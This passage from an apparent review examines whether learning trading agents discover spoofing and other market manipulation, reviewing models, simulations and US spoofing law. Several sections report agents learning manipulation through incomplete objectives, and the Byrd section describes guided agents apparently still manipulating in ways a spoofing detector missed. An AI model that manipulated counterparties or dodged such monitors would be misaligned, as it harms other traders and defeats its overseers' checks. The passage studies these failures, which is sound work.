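**C3** requires that a large buy order make a buy-heavy book more likely, and a neutral or sell-heavy book less likely, than if nobody posted a large order. In symbols, $1-\kappa>p_{BH|\omega}$, $\kappa/2<p_{N|\omega}$ and $\kappa/2<p_{SH|\omega}$ for every current regime $\omega$, where $p_{N|\omega}$ is the probability that the book moves from $\omega$ to neutral if nobody posts a large order. The same must hold for large sell orders, with buy-heavy and sell-heavy swapped.

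**C4** requires the two best fill probabilities, selling in a buy-heavy book and buying in a sell-heavy one, to be close to each other. With $m=\max\{p^a_N,p^b_N\}$, it is

$$p^a_{BH}-p^b_{SH}<(p^b_{SH}-m)\,\min\left\{\frac{p_{N|BH}-\kappa/2}{p_{BH|BH}-\kappa/2},\ \frac{p_{N|N}-\kappa/2}{p_{BH|N}-\kappa/2}\right\}$$

$$p^b_{SH}-p^a_{BH}<(p^a_{BH}-m)\,\min\left\{\frac{p_{N|SH}-\kappa/2}{p_{SH|SH}-\kappa/2},\ \frac{p_{N|N}-\kappa/2}{p_{SH|N}-\kappa/2}\right\}$$

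This condition determines whether controlling the book is worthwhile. When an agent sells in a buy-heavy book, a small order may leave the book buy-heavy, but the book may also turn neutral, where neither side fills well. A large sell order guarantees a sell-heavy book next. If the two tilted books are about equally good, guaranteeing a tilt is better than risking a neutral book for the chance to stay in the slightly better one. For Amazon at half a second with $\kappa=0$, the left side of the first inequality is 0.0933 − 0.0863 = 0.0070 and the right side is 0.0297 × 0.32/0.52 = 0.0183, so it holds. The second holds because its left side is negative.

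If all of this is true, some values of $\alpha$ make manipulation optimal for a long agent in a sell-heavy book and for a short agent in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book it is guaranteed for one of the two. Long agents manipulate there if

$$p^b_N-p^a_N>c\,(p^b_{SH}-p^a_{BH}),\qquad c=\frac{\delta(1-3\kappa/2)}{1+\delta(1-3\kappa/2)},$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor, and short agents do if the inequality is reversed. The left side compares what buying and selling earn now, and the right side compares what the two tilted books will earn later. Amazon's neutral probabilities are equal at half a second and its buy-heavy book is the better one to reach, so the long agent is the one that manipulates.

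The theorem doesn't give the values of $\alpha$, so passing the test does not show that a given firm's agent will manipulate. Failing it does not rule out manipulation either, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### Six Nasdaq stocks

García Arenas applied the test to his April 2023 data on six stocks at all three step lengths, which gives 18 cases. At the start of each step, he placed an imaginary one-unit order at the back of the queue and checked in the records whether it would have traded before the step ended. C1 and C2 hold in all 18 cases. He reports that C4 fails only for Microsoft with half-second steps, and concludes that Nasdaq conditions allow an algorithm to learn manipulation in every stock.

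The numbers support a slightly weaker conclusion. Apple at half a second fails the second line of C4, which requires 0.0193 to be less than 0.0231 × 0.32/0.52, or 0.0142. Microsoft at one second also fails. Both pass under an easier version of the condition that Cartea and his co-authors used in February 2024. The results in the thesis match that version, so the table was probably not updated when the theorem changed.

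The ordering of fill probabilities also has an exception. García Arenas writes that it holds for every stock and step length, but Tesla's buy orders at one second fill with probability 0.2660 in a neutral book and 0.2661 in a buy-heavy one, the reverse of the stated ordering. The gap is far too small to matter in practice, and sampling error could easily explain it. On the printed figures, though, the theorem strictly applies to 14 of the 18 cases.

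The missing cases are not evidence of safety. García Arenas also solved the model numerically for each stock, with $\alpha=0.0001$ and a discount factor of 0.95. In Microsoft at half a second, where C4 fails under either version, the optimal strategy still produced about 26 manipulative sequences in 50 steps when the agent started with no inventory. (This count includes sequences that begin at zero inventory, which the formal definition leaves out.)

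A more serious limitation is that the Nasdaq test sets $\kappa$ to zero. It measures how fill probabilities vary between books but assumes that a large order always tilts the next book. García Arenas calculates how large $\kappa$ could be before C3 fails. For most of the stocks, the limit is between 0.2 and 0.5. For Cisco and Intel he puts it between 0.04 and 0.2, but Cisco's rounded transition probabilities at half a second imply a limit nearer 0.02. At that limit, a large order in Cisco would have to tilt the next book about 98% of the time for the theorem to apply. He did not estimate how often large orders do so in any of the six stocks.

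### When the agent wants its misleading order to fill

A spoofer normally hopes that the misleading order won't trade. García Arenas checked whether an agent following the optimal strategy also does better when its large buy order doesn't fill, by comparing its expected future reward in that case with its expected future reward if the order fills. Saying that the agent "prefers" one outcome means only that the expected reward is higher.

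He plots both for an agent that is long two shares in a sell-heavy book, using Amazon and Cisco data. For each stock, the range of inventory aversion where manipulation is optimal contains a cutoff. The agent prefers that its order fill when its aversion is below the cutoff, and that it not fill when its aversion is above.

A rough calculation for Amazon shows why. The average spread is about 1.2 cents, so a fill earns $0.006 at once. It also gives the agent a third share, which raises the penalty from $4\alpha$ to $9\alpha$ per step. With $\alpha=0.00001$, the extra penalty is $0.00005 per step and would take 120 steps to cancel the income from the fill. In a buy-heavy book, the agent can expect to sell a share in about 11 steps, so it gains from both the fill and the sale, which the tilted book has made quicker. With $\alpha=0.001$, the extra penalty is $0.005 per step and exceeds the income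 from the fill by the second step. If an agent this averse to holding shares still posted the order, it would want the order to remain unfilled.

The less averse agent engages in round-trip manipulation and the more averse one in spoofing. The thesis distinguishes between the two. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, November 2023) called both spoofing, although it noted that the agent sometimes seeks to have its orders filled.

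The outcome of a single order does not show whether a spoofer or a round-trip manipulator placed it. A spoofer's order can fill by accident, and a round-trip manipulator's order usually expires unfilled, since even in the model's favourable case it trades less than 9% of the time. Two agents with different values of $\alpha$ could therefore leave identical order records. Telling them apart would require their value estimates, or at least enough orders to see how each agent behaves after a fill.

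García Arenas again points to the size of the order to answer the objection that an agent that wants its orders to fill is simply making a market. In the model, an honest market maker would never need a large order, because a small one has the same chance of a fill and the same reward. This argument is less convincing outside the model, where a larger order can earn more because more of it can trade.

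### What "unintentional" means here

*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) presents an earlier model in which an investor selling a position can use spoof orders and weighs the extra revenue against the expected fine. The investor spoofs less as the fine rises. Because spoofing is an explicit part of this strategy, someone who programmed it would know its purpose.

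The learning agent's objective is to earn money while keeping inventory small, and manipulation is sometimes the best way to achieve it. The agent has no action labelled "spoof" and faces no fine for manipulating. García Arenas calls the manipulation unintentional because the market maker never gave the algorithm a manipulative action. He distinguishes it from the odd behaviour of an algorithm that has failed to learn its task. That behaviour varies between algorithms and is hard to predict.

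The agent manipulates because its objective is incomplete. The training has worked, and a developer won't find a mistake in the code. More data, longer training or a better algorithm would tend to fix a training failure, but an agent that pursues this objective more effectively is more likely to find the manipulative strategy.

The claim that the actions are innocent deserves some scepticism, though. Two of the seven post a large order and always withdraw it before the next step. Such an order has no honest use in the model, so a developer who supplied this list of actions would have supplied most of the manipulation, and the algorithm would only have learned when to use it.

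Real action sets can contain the same ingredients for better reasons. The agent of Cheridito and Weiss, for example, needs to vary its order sizes because larger orders can earn more. Such an agent can post a large order, observe the reaction and trade on the other side without a special action for doing so.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that the tilt outlasts the order is the most important and the least well supported. A buy-heavy Amazon book is still buy-heavy half a second later only 52% of the time. C3 requires a false tilt to persist more often than a genuine one, because the book must be buy-heavy at least 74% of the time after the agent has withdrawn its large buy order.

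García Arenas supports the assumption by noting that more buy than sell volume arrives when the book is buy-heavy. But traders also cancel more bids than asks. Multiplying his order rates by average order sizes shows that when Amazon's book is buy-heavy, traders add about 447 shares per second to the bids and cancel 386, a net gain of 61. They add 370 to the asks and cancel 282, a net gain of 88. These figures suggest that the book tends to return to balance.

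In practice, an agent might avoid the problem by leaving the large order in the book while it posts the sell order, as the spoofer in the first section did and many real spoofers do. The model cannot represent this because the agent takes one action per step and every order expires when the step ends. One can therefore read the lasting tilt as a stand-in for two overlapping orders. That reading makes the tilt more plausible, but the model should then count the large order's fill risk in both steps instead of only the first.

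The model assumes that other traders react to a false tilt exactly as they react to a genuine one, and that they never learn. The earlier evidence gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. In the two-step example with the corrected timing, a large buy followed by a sale earns more than a small buy followed by a sale only if the sale fills with probability above 0.0835. A genuine shift from sell-heavy to buy-heavy raises that probability from 0.0451 to 0.0933, so a false tilt would need to have about four-fifths of the genuine effect for the large buy to earn more.

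If traders adapt, the fill and transition probabilities change, and García Arenas suggests rechecking the conditions with the new values. This is a way to monitor the market, but it does not predict where the market ends up. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, some traders kept using the order book after a spoofer arrived, which suggests that adaptation weakens the incentive to manipulate without removing it.

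The limit of one filled unit leaves out most of a spoofer's risk. At half-second steps, the best bid in Amazon holds 533 shares on average and the best ask 571. From there, an agent would need to add about 610 shares to the bid to make the book buy-heavy. Sell market orders are rare in a buy-heavy book, but they average 182 shares, so one that reached the agent's order could fill many units at once. García Arenas tried a version in which two units can fill, half as often as one does, and manipulation was still optimal in Amazon and Cisco. But two units are far fewer than 610, and the squared penalty on a large accidental fill would be extremely high.

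The missing cancellation decision, by contrast, makes spoofing riskier for the modelled agent than it would be for a real one. The modelled agent has to leave its large order in place until the step ends, whereas a real one could watch the queue in front of its order and withdraw when a fill became likely. García Arenas left cancellation out because the model would have had to keep track of outstanding orders. He also points out that on Nasdaq an order can carry an expiry time, so a trader can get the effect of a cancellation without sending one.

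The model also treats the price as equally likely to rise or fall whatever the book looks like. García Arenas acknowledges that imbalance predicts price changes, and argues that manipulation would be more profitable if false orders moved the price too. The assumption has another effect, which he doesn't discuss. It overstates the income from "buy, then buy" in the example, because the price is likely to fall after the agent buys in a genuinely sell-heavy book. Likewise, the price is likely to rise after the agent sells into a genuinely buy-heavy book. If the agent created the tilt itself, the tilt doesn't reflect good news, so the price is less likely to rise after the sale. Adding adverse selection to the model could therefore make false tilts more attractive relative to real ones.

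The main result largely held under several changes to the model. Manipulation remained optimal for some values of $\alpha$ when the price had a slight upward trend or the agent could post at three price levels on each side. It also appeared when trading ended after 30 steps, mostly at inventories close to zero. García Arenas also found it with two learning market makers. The single-agent variations are computed examples rather than proofs, and all assume that a large order tilts the next book.

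The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the optimal strategy. Q-learning finds it in a small, stable problem if it keeps trying every action in every state. No comparable guarantee exists for neural networks trained on a full order book, or for markets that change while the agent learns.

The reward for manipulating is also small compared with the noise. In the long-run Amazon calculation, the best manipulative strategy earned 0.014 half-spreads per step more than the best honest one. An agent would need about 3,000 steps of each strategy, or 25 minutes, to detect that difference at two standard errors from fill income alone. If it also holds one share whose price moves by a tick at every step, as in the model, it needs roughly 110,000 steps of each, or 16 hours of trading. A simulator can generate that much experience quickly, but an agent in a live market would need several days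 and would have to post large orders often enough to learn their effects.

García Arenas computed the single-agent results with policy iteration, a method that calculates the best strategy from a complete description of the market, including the rule that large orders tilt the book. The results show that manipulation can be the best strategy in such a market, but the agent did not have to discover this from experience.

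## What learning agents did in simulated markets

Researchers have built simulated markets to test whether an agent can discover manipulation by posting orders and observing how much those orders earn. The experiments differ in how much of the manipulation the researchers supplied in advance, from a ready-made spoofing action to a list of ordinary orders that the agent had to combine itself.

### A ready-made spoofing action

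Martínez-Miranda and colleagues modelled a trader who wants to build up holdings of two futures contracts while prices are rising. The model is a grid in which each square stands for a level of portfolio growth, and the trader moves between squares by buying or selling one of the contracts. An obstacle on one square represents a shortage of sellers of the second contract. The trader can go around it or use a "manipulative buy" action, which moves the obstacle out of the way.

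Each step carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The researchers found the best policy by value iteration, which recalculates the value of every square until the values stop changing. From the square next to the obstacle, the trader reaches the goal in two steps with manipulation and in four without it. In most squares, manipulative actions were among the best choices, often tied with honest ones.

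Raising the penalty for each manipulative action to 4.53 made the best policy entirely honest. This threshold depends heavily on how the model rewards reaching the goal. It is consistent with a reward of 1 at every step after arrival, since arriving two steps early is then worth about 4.52. If the goal gave a reward only once, a penalty of about 3 would be enough. The threshold was similar, at 4.91, for pinging, in which a trader posts orders and cancels them almost instantly to find hidden ones. Making manipulation less reliable had a weaker effect. Even when it moved the obstacle only one time in ten, manipulative actions stayed among the best choices in several squares.

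Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also compared average profits over 92-day periods, using historical closing values of two US stock indexes. Buying and holding earned 5.83%, honest active trading 6.85% and spoofing 7.68%. Orders can't change historical prices, so the advantage of spoofing must come from an assumption about its effect. The gap between honest trading and spoofing is small compared with the standard deviation of about six percentage points.

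This work helps explain when a trader who already knows how to spoof would do it. It doesn't show that an agent would discover spoofing, because the model already included both the action and its effect.

### Learning to move prices by trading

In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which tries many strategies, keeps the most profitable ones and varies them. According to *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), the algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump strategy (buying to raise the price, then selling) in an artificial market. Mizuta did not give the algorithm this strategy, but he did supply the trend followers who made it profitable.

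An agent can also profit from manipulation while losing money on its trades. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) studied a trader with a stake in a benchmark, a published reference price that determines what other contracts pay. They used deep reinforcement learning to generate some of the trader's strategies. The trader did worse in the market but gained more from the benchmark. Its objective gave it an incentive to move the price from the beginning. A market maker would have a similar incentive if its reward included options or other contracts tied to the price it helps to set.

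Tsaknaki and colleagues asked how much experience an agent needs to find a profitable manipulation. In their simulated market, a trade of size $v$ moves the price by $\theta |v|^{\delta}$ in the direction of the trade, with $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Because the exponent is small, a trade 20 times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at once. Each trade also worsens the trader's own price by 0.0003 for every unit traded.

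Suppose a trader buys 0.07 units at each of 20 steps and sells all 1.4 units at the last step. The trader pays an average of 0.00075 above the starting price and sells at 0.00111 above it, so the expected profit is about 0.0005. This is trade-based manipulation because every order fills and the price responds only to completed trades.

The learning agent observed its inventory, the time and the price. It used two neural networks, one to choose the trade size and one to estimate its value, and it trained on 500 rounds of 21 steps. A rival method used the correct form of the price model but had to estimate its parameters from either 500 or 5,000 simulated large trades. The researchers then tested each strategy on 1,000 new rounds. The table gives average profit per round in units of 0.0001.

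| Volatility | Learning agent (500 rounds) | Rival (500 trades) | Rival (5,000 trades) | Computed strategy with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

With the same amount of data, the learning agent did far better than its rival, whose estimation errors led to heavy losses. Tsaknaki and colleagues also report that, at intermediate volatility, the agent beat the rival even when the rival had ten times as much data, but the difference between their results (5 and 1) is small enough to be sampling error. At the lowest volatility, the rival with more data won.

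At the highest volatility, neither the learning agent nor the strategy with full knowledge earned a statistically significant profit. The researchers derived this volatility from real data, using Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The other two values are less than a fifth and about an eighth of it. In this model, a manipulation can exist in theory but be too small to detect among ordinary price movements.

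Some of the agent's behaviour also came from the set-up. The simulator forced the agent to end each round with no inventory, so a series of purchases always led to a sale. The published reward for each step is $S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$, where $S_t$ is the price, $v_t$ the quantity bought and $\kappa$ the cost coefficient. This formula counts the value of a purchase as a gain, although the trader pays that money out. The agent therefore learned to buy for 20 steps. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first.

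The agent mostly still had to learn how much to trade. If it buys at a steady rate for 20 steps, any rate below about 0.14 units per step has a positive expected profit. The agent learned to trade less aggressively from 500 rounds of noisy data, which is an achievement. The experiment is weaker evidence that an agent rewarded only with its actual cash flow would discover the round trip on its own.

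*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) shows how two learners can push up a price together without communicating. One represents all market makers and sets how strongly the price responds to trades. The other represents all the traders who trade with them. Both hold some of the asset and value it at the market price, and neither can sell what it doesn't own. Each learner's expected gain is the expected price change multiplied by its holdings, so both benefit when the price rises.

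If purchases and sales are equally frequent, and each purchase raises the price by 2% while each sale lowers it by 1%, the price drifts upwards by about 0.5% per round relative to where it would be without the trades. Foscari and colleagues prove that learners who gradually adjust their strategies towards higher expected wealth reach this kind of overpricing in finite time. The market maker in their model chooses price sensitivity and posts no individual quotes, so the proof does not cover quote-based manipulation. But it shows a risk in rewards that value inventory at the current price, because an agent can earn reward from a price rise it helped to cause.

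### Byrd's experiment with an order book

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, David Byrd gave his agent a way to mislead other traders with orders that never fill. His simulated market contained three groups of traders. Five hundred submitted orders at random prices around their own valuation of the stock. Another 500 bought or sold when the market price differed from their valuation. The last ten were imbalance traders, fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. This is the group a spoofer can mislead directly.

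The learning agent is not a market maker. It either holds a fixed number of shares or holds none, and it never sells short. Its reward is the gain or loss when it closes a position, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange. Its state consists of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds shares, whether it has open orders and whether it could now sell at its target profit. It has six actions:

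- buy the fixed quantity at once
- post a limit order to buy slightly below the current price
- sell all its shares
- cancel all open orders
- cancel its open orders and post a new limit order to buy
- do nothing

To spoof with these actions, the agent buys shares, posts a large buy order below the best bid, sells once the price has risen, and cancels the buy order.

Byrd made this sequence easy for the agent to express, but he did not give it the sequence or reward it for spoofing. Before training the agent, he wrote a spoofing policy by hand with the same states and actions and confirmed that it was profitable. One of the states records whether the market has moved since the agent placed an unfilled order, which a spoofer can use to decide when to reposition its bids. He also fixed the order size and its distance from the best bid. The agent had to learn when to use each action and that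 the sequence was profitable.

All the learning agents used Q-learning. Each trained for ten simulated market days, and Byrd then tested it for another ten. He ran ten such experiments for each version. A restricted agent, which could only buy at once, sell or do nothing, earned an average of $405 a day and lost money on 5% of days.

The unrestricted agent earned far more. With orders of 2,500 shares it made $61,764 a day, and other sizes were more profitable still:

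| Order size (shares) | Learning agent | Nine slower imbalance traders, each | Fastest imbalance trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | −$118,565 | $63,851 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | −$293,520 | $20,455 |
| 1,250 | $119,480 | −$499,619 | −$73,265 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | −$546,697 | −$101,012 |
| 2,000 | $96,195 | −$614,292 | −$143,260 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | −$756,587 | −$214,718 |

Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing and score it on a scale from 0 to 1. The unrestricted agent's average score across all sizes was 0.755, while the restricted agent's score was 0.000. Together with the imbalance traders' losses, these scores are good evidence that the unrestricted agent had learned to spoof.

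The restricted agent couldn't post limit orders, so the increase from $405 to $61,764 combines the effects of posting and cancelling them. Testing an agent that could post orders but not cancel them would have separated the two effects.

The agent's profit halved as order size rose from 1,500 to 2,500 shares, while the imbalance traders' losses kept growing. A supervisor who judged the harm by the spoofer's profit would therefore underestimate it for the largest orders. Byrd observed that the agent occasionally suffered catastrophic losses and suggests that these happened when its misleading orders were accidentally filled.

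At 2,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $7.0 million a day, but the agent earned less than 1% of that. Almost all the rest went to the 1,000 traders in the other two groups, who don't use the order book to predict prices. These traders gained from spoofing, whereas Brogaard and his co-authors found higher trading costs in Canada.

The simulation probably exaggerates both the losses and the bystanders' gains because the imbalance traders never adapt. A real trader who lost $750,000 a day by following the order book would stop, as some traders did in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

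### Whether guidance stopped the manipulation

Byrd next tried to keep the agent's full list of actions while discouraging it from spoofing. He used the detector in two ways. The first, reward shaping, reduces the reward for closing a profitable position:

$$r' = r\,[1-\Theta(a_0{:}a_{19})].$$

Here $r$ is the original reward and $\Theta$ is the detector's reading for the agent's last 20 actions visible to the exchange. A profit of $500 with a reading of 0.8 counts as $100, so the agent learns to place less value on the actions that led to it.

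The second method, action reranking, changes the probability of each action before the agent chooses. Without guidance, the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate of future reward. With guidance, the probability is

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)\,[1-\Theta(a,\,a_0{:}a_{18})]}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)\,[1-\Theta(j,\,a_0{:}a_{18})]}}.$$

The detector now scores the history as it would look if the agent took action $a$ next. Suppose the agent can either cancel its orders or do nothing. Cancelling has an estimate of 2 and a detector reading of 0.9, while doing nothing has an estimate of 1 and a reading of 0. Guidance reduces the probability of cancelling from 73% to 31%.

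When the estimates are negative, this formula makes suspicious actions more likely instead of less, because multiplying a negative estimate by a small number brings it closer to zero. With the same readings, if cancelling has an estimate of −2 and doing nothing has an estimate of −1, the probability of cancelling rises from 27% to 69%. Even with positive estimates, the formula makes a flagged action less likely but doesn't forbid it.

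A different weakness of reward shaping is that the agent receives its reward when it sells, while a spoofer usually cancels its misleading orders afterward. The history at the time of the reward may therefore contain cancellations from earlier rounds but not the one that completes the current sequence.

The table shows average daily results for all six versions of the agent. The last two columns give the average per trader, first for traders who compare the price with a valuation and then for traders who submit random orders.

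| Agent | Detector reading | Agent's profit | Slower imbalance traders, each | Fastest imbalance trader | Valuation traders, each | Random traders, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed policy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 | $1,985 | −$30 | $55 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 | $2,123 | −$32 | $59 |
| Spoofing fixed policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 | −$14,827 | $531 | $2,261 |
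| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 | −$214,718 | $3,413 | $10,510 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 | −$10,882 | $263 | $1,268 |
| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 | −$12,070 | $227 | $1,263 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned high profits without learning to spoof, which is correct if spoofing means a high detector reading, as he defines it. Although he does not say so, the effects on other traders suggest that the guided agents probably still manipulated the market in ways the detector missed.

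The slower imbalance traders lost about 50 times as much with the guided agents as with the honest policy. The fastest imbalance trader went from a gain to a loss, and the valuation traders went from a small loss to a gain. Both changes also appeared under the hand-written spoofing policy. For most groups, the guided agents' results were similar to that policy's but roughly half the size.

The agent's profit supports the same conclusion. Reranking cut the detector reading by 94% but profit by only 65%. If the agent had simply spoofed less often and its profit had fallen in proportion to the reading, it would have earned about $3,500 a day instead of $21,871. The guided agents also earned about 40 times as much as the agents that could not or did not spoof, a difference that is hard to explain by a more flexible choice of honest orders.

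A gap in the detector could explain this. The detector checks only whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and on which side of the book. It does not account for order size, although large buy orders make the book look buy-heavy. An agent could lower the detector's reading by changing the sequence of orders and cancellations while still displaying the same false demand. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector can identify. He also describes earlier work in which Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman (2020) trained a spoofing agent to avoid detection by making its orders resemble market making.

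An innocent explanation is also possible, because a trader who posted bids of the same size and let them fill would tilt the order book too. The honest policy never posts limit orders, so it doesn't show how much such genuine bids would cost the imbalance traders. Deciding between the explanations would require results for a trader who does post them, or the guided agents' order records.

Order size also makes it hard to say how much guidance helped, because Byrd does not state what size the guided agents used. In the main comparison, against the unrestricted agent with 2,500-share orders, the guided agents cut the slower imbalance traders' losses by almost 90% and avoided the catastrophic losses. But with orders of only 750 shares, the unrestricted agent earned $23,644, close to what the guided agents earned, and the slower imbalance traders lost $118,565 each. If the guided agents also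 used small orders, guidance may have achieved much less than the main comparison suggests.

### Market makers trained against imbalance traders

Cheridito and Weiss trained their agent in a market where it could profit from misleading other traders. The agent can quote at three price levels on each side and, unlike García Arenas's agent, keep a misleading order in the book while a genuine one waits to fill. It decides every 30 seconds, which leaves other traders plenty of time to react.

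The simulated traders in this market react very strongly to order-book imbalance. When the imbalance is 0.5, the traders who follow it send two buy market orders per second, while the random traders send about 0.09. Moving from an imbalance of −0.5 to 0.5 multiplies the arrival rate of buy market orders by about 24, compared with a factor of nine between sell-heavy and buy-heavy books in Apple stock. The traders also respond to volume beyond the best prices, giving the second level about half the weight of the best price and the third about a quarter. A large order could therefore influence them from a level where it is unlikely to fill.

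Cheridito and Weiss found that the agent earned more when the market included traders who follow the current imbalance. With random traders only, an agent that could place up to 2 lots (a lot is the smallest tradable unit) earned an average of 6.03 ticks per lot in a ten-minute episode. With the imbalance traders added, it earned 9.11. The average for an agent with 20 lots rose from 4.66 to 5.68. The researchers attribute the agent's advantage over simpler policies to its use of predictive information in the order book.

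The results for different sizes favour the researchers' explanation over the possibility that tilting the book raised earnings. An agent with 2 lots has little influence on the imbalance, but its earnings rose by 51%, compared with 22% for the agent with 20 lots. A simple policy that always posts one lot at each best price also earned more, 5.47 instead of 4.40, so some of the increase probably came from the additional trading.

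The reported quotes don't show whether the agent was spoofing. When it held a long position of at least half its maximum order volume, it placed most of its orders on the sell side, as an honest market maker would. A spoofer with shares to sell would display a large buy order. But Cheridito and Weiss report averages over all such moments, which could miss a large bid at one step followed by a sale at the next. With 20 lots, the agent's orders were also more evenly split between the two sides, so it kept a substantial volume of bids while it had inventory to sell.

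Its cancellations are similarly ambiguous. The agent with 20 lots cancelled 40% of its limit order volume in the market with random traders. This rose to 47% when traders who follow the current imbalance were added, and to 56% when traders who follow past imbalance were also added. In the last market, 22.5% of the cancelled volume had entered the book at the third-best price, compared with 8.3% of the filled volume. A manipulative agent might well behave like this, but so might an honest one, because orders further from the best price avoid some bad trades and are less likely to fill before the agent revises its quotes.

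Cheridito and Weiss did not test their agent for manipulation. Their simulator would allow a direct test, by comparison with a market in which the other traders exclude the agent's orders when they calculate the imbalance. If a trained agent earned less in that market, the difference would measure what it gained from the other traders' reactions to its quotes.

A market with one learning agent also leaves out competition. A second market maker might take the sales the first one tried to attract, or learn to trade against a false tilt in the first one's quotes. García Arenas's version with two learning market makers suggests that competition does not necessarily remove the incentive to manipulate.

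### Recent work and the live market

Several researchers have extended these experiments since 2022. Warlick, in a student report at Bowdoin College, applied more advanced reinforcement learning to Byrd's simulated market and added several learning agents. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement-learning trader control of a language model that posts to a social media feed. Other simulated traders read the feed, so the agent can try information-based manipulation through its posts as well as quote-based manipulation through its orders.

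In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes research on the potential for AI traders to collude and manipulate markets. He warns that findings about human traders may not apply to markets where autonomous algorithms trade with one another. Simulations have a similar problem, because most of the simulated traders described here follow fixed rules, and a market full of learning agents might respond quite differently to a misleading order.

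No agent in this section's experiments traded in a live market. Foscari and colleagues cite real-world data from a 2025 study by Zhang and Zhang, in which algorithms exploited small mispricings and amplified them into large bubbles. Such data may show that algorithms distort prices, but a bubble is not evidence that an agent posted misleading quotes.

To document quote-based manipulation in a live market, an investigator would need to show that the agent's displayed orders changed what other traders did and that the agent learned to favour those orders because of that reaction. The firm that runs the agent is in the best position to check this because it has both the order records and the trained policy.

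## When an unintended strategy breaks the law

Suppose a trading firm runs a reinforcement-learning market maker on an exchange. The agent has shares to sell and the book is sell-heavy, so it posts a large buy order, withdraws it half a second later, and offers a share for sale in the resulting buy-heavy book. It does this hundreds of times a day. Nobody at the firm programmed this sequence or has noticed it.

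Whether the firm has broken the law depends largely on where the agent trades. On a US futures exchange, the firm has probably not committed spoofing, because the ban there requires intent. On a European or British exchange, it has probably manipulated the market, because the regulator only has to show that the orders were likely to mislead. US securities law falls between the two.

### Three bans and three mental states

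The Commodity Exchange Act governs US futures and swaps. In 2010 Congress added three bans on disruptive trading to it, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) explained in official guidance. According to the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), each ban requires a different state of mind:

- **Violating bids or offers** means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. It requires no intent, although the CFTC does not plan to pursue someone who does it once by accident.
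- **Disrupting the close** means showing "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading while the exchange determines a settlement price. Negligence is not enough.
- **Spoofing** means "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Recklessness is not enough.

The CFTC defines conduct as reckless if it falls so far below ordinary care that it is very hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. A firm that released an agent without checking how it used large orders might meet that standard and still not have spoofed. *Learning Not to Spoof* also infers from the guidance that a trading agent's inadvertent spoofing may not currently be a violation.

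Futures firms had asked for an even narrower law. The Futures Industry Association argued that without a requirement of manipulative intent, the bans would catch legitimate practices that look the same from outside. The CFTC refused because the statute contains no such requirement. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that someone meant to cancel the order, but not that they meant to move the price or deceive anyone. The firm in the example could argue in its defense that nobody there had planned to cancel those orders, but not that it never wanted to mislead other traders.

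That defence is weaker if the firm used the action list in García Arenas's model, because the developer then knew that any unfilled large order would expire at the end of the step. But knowing that an order will expire if it doesn't fill is different from intending it not to fill. Traders also use short-lived orders for honest reasons, and in its 2011 proposal the CFTC said it would not treat orders and cancellations as spoofing if they were part of a good-faith attempt to trade.

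The time of day also matters. If the agent runs the same sequence while the exchange is setting the settlement price, the second ban applies, and recklessness is enough to violate it. Conduct shortly before the close can also count if it disrupts trading during the close. An agent that learned one strategy for the whole day could therefore expose its firm to much more legal risk in the last few minutes.

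Two other provisions of the Act could apply at any time of day. CFTC Rule 180.1 prohibits manipulative and deceptive devices, whether used intentionally or recklessly. A separate ban on price manipulation requires specific intent and an artificial price, so it is harder to apply to an agent that mostly changes how quickly its own orders fill. Rule 180.1 is the more serious threat to the firm in the example. The CFTC would have to show that the misleading orders were a deceptive device and that someone at the firm was at least reckless about them.

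### How prosecutors proved intent

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the spoofing ban. In 2011 he traded futures with two programs that placed a small order on one side of the order book and large orders on the other. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. A jury convicted him in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

Much of the evidence about Coscia's intent came from the design of the programs. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted large orders that worked as decoys. The programs cancelled those orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as one of them began to fill, or once the small order had traded. A trader who wanted the large orders to fill would have had no reason to cancel them as soon as one began to fill.

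The trading records supported this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Coscia argued that traders routinely use orders that cancel automatically under certain conditions. The appeals court answered that those traders want their orders to execute unless the condition occurs, whereas he had never wanted his large orders to execute.

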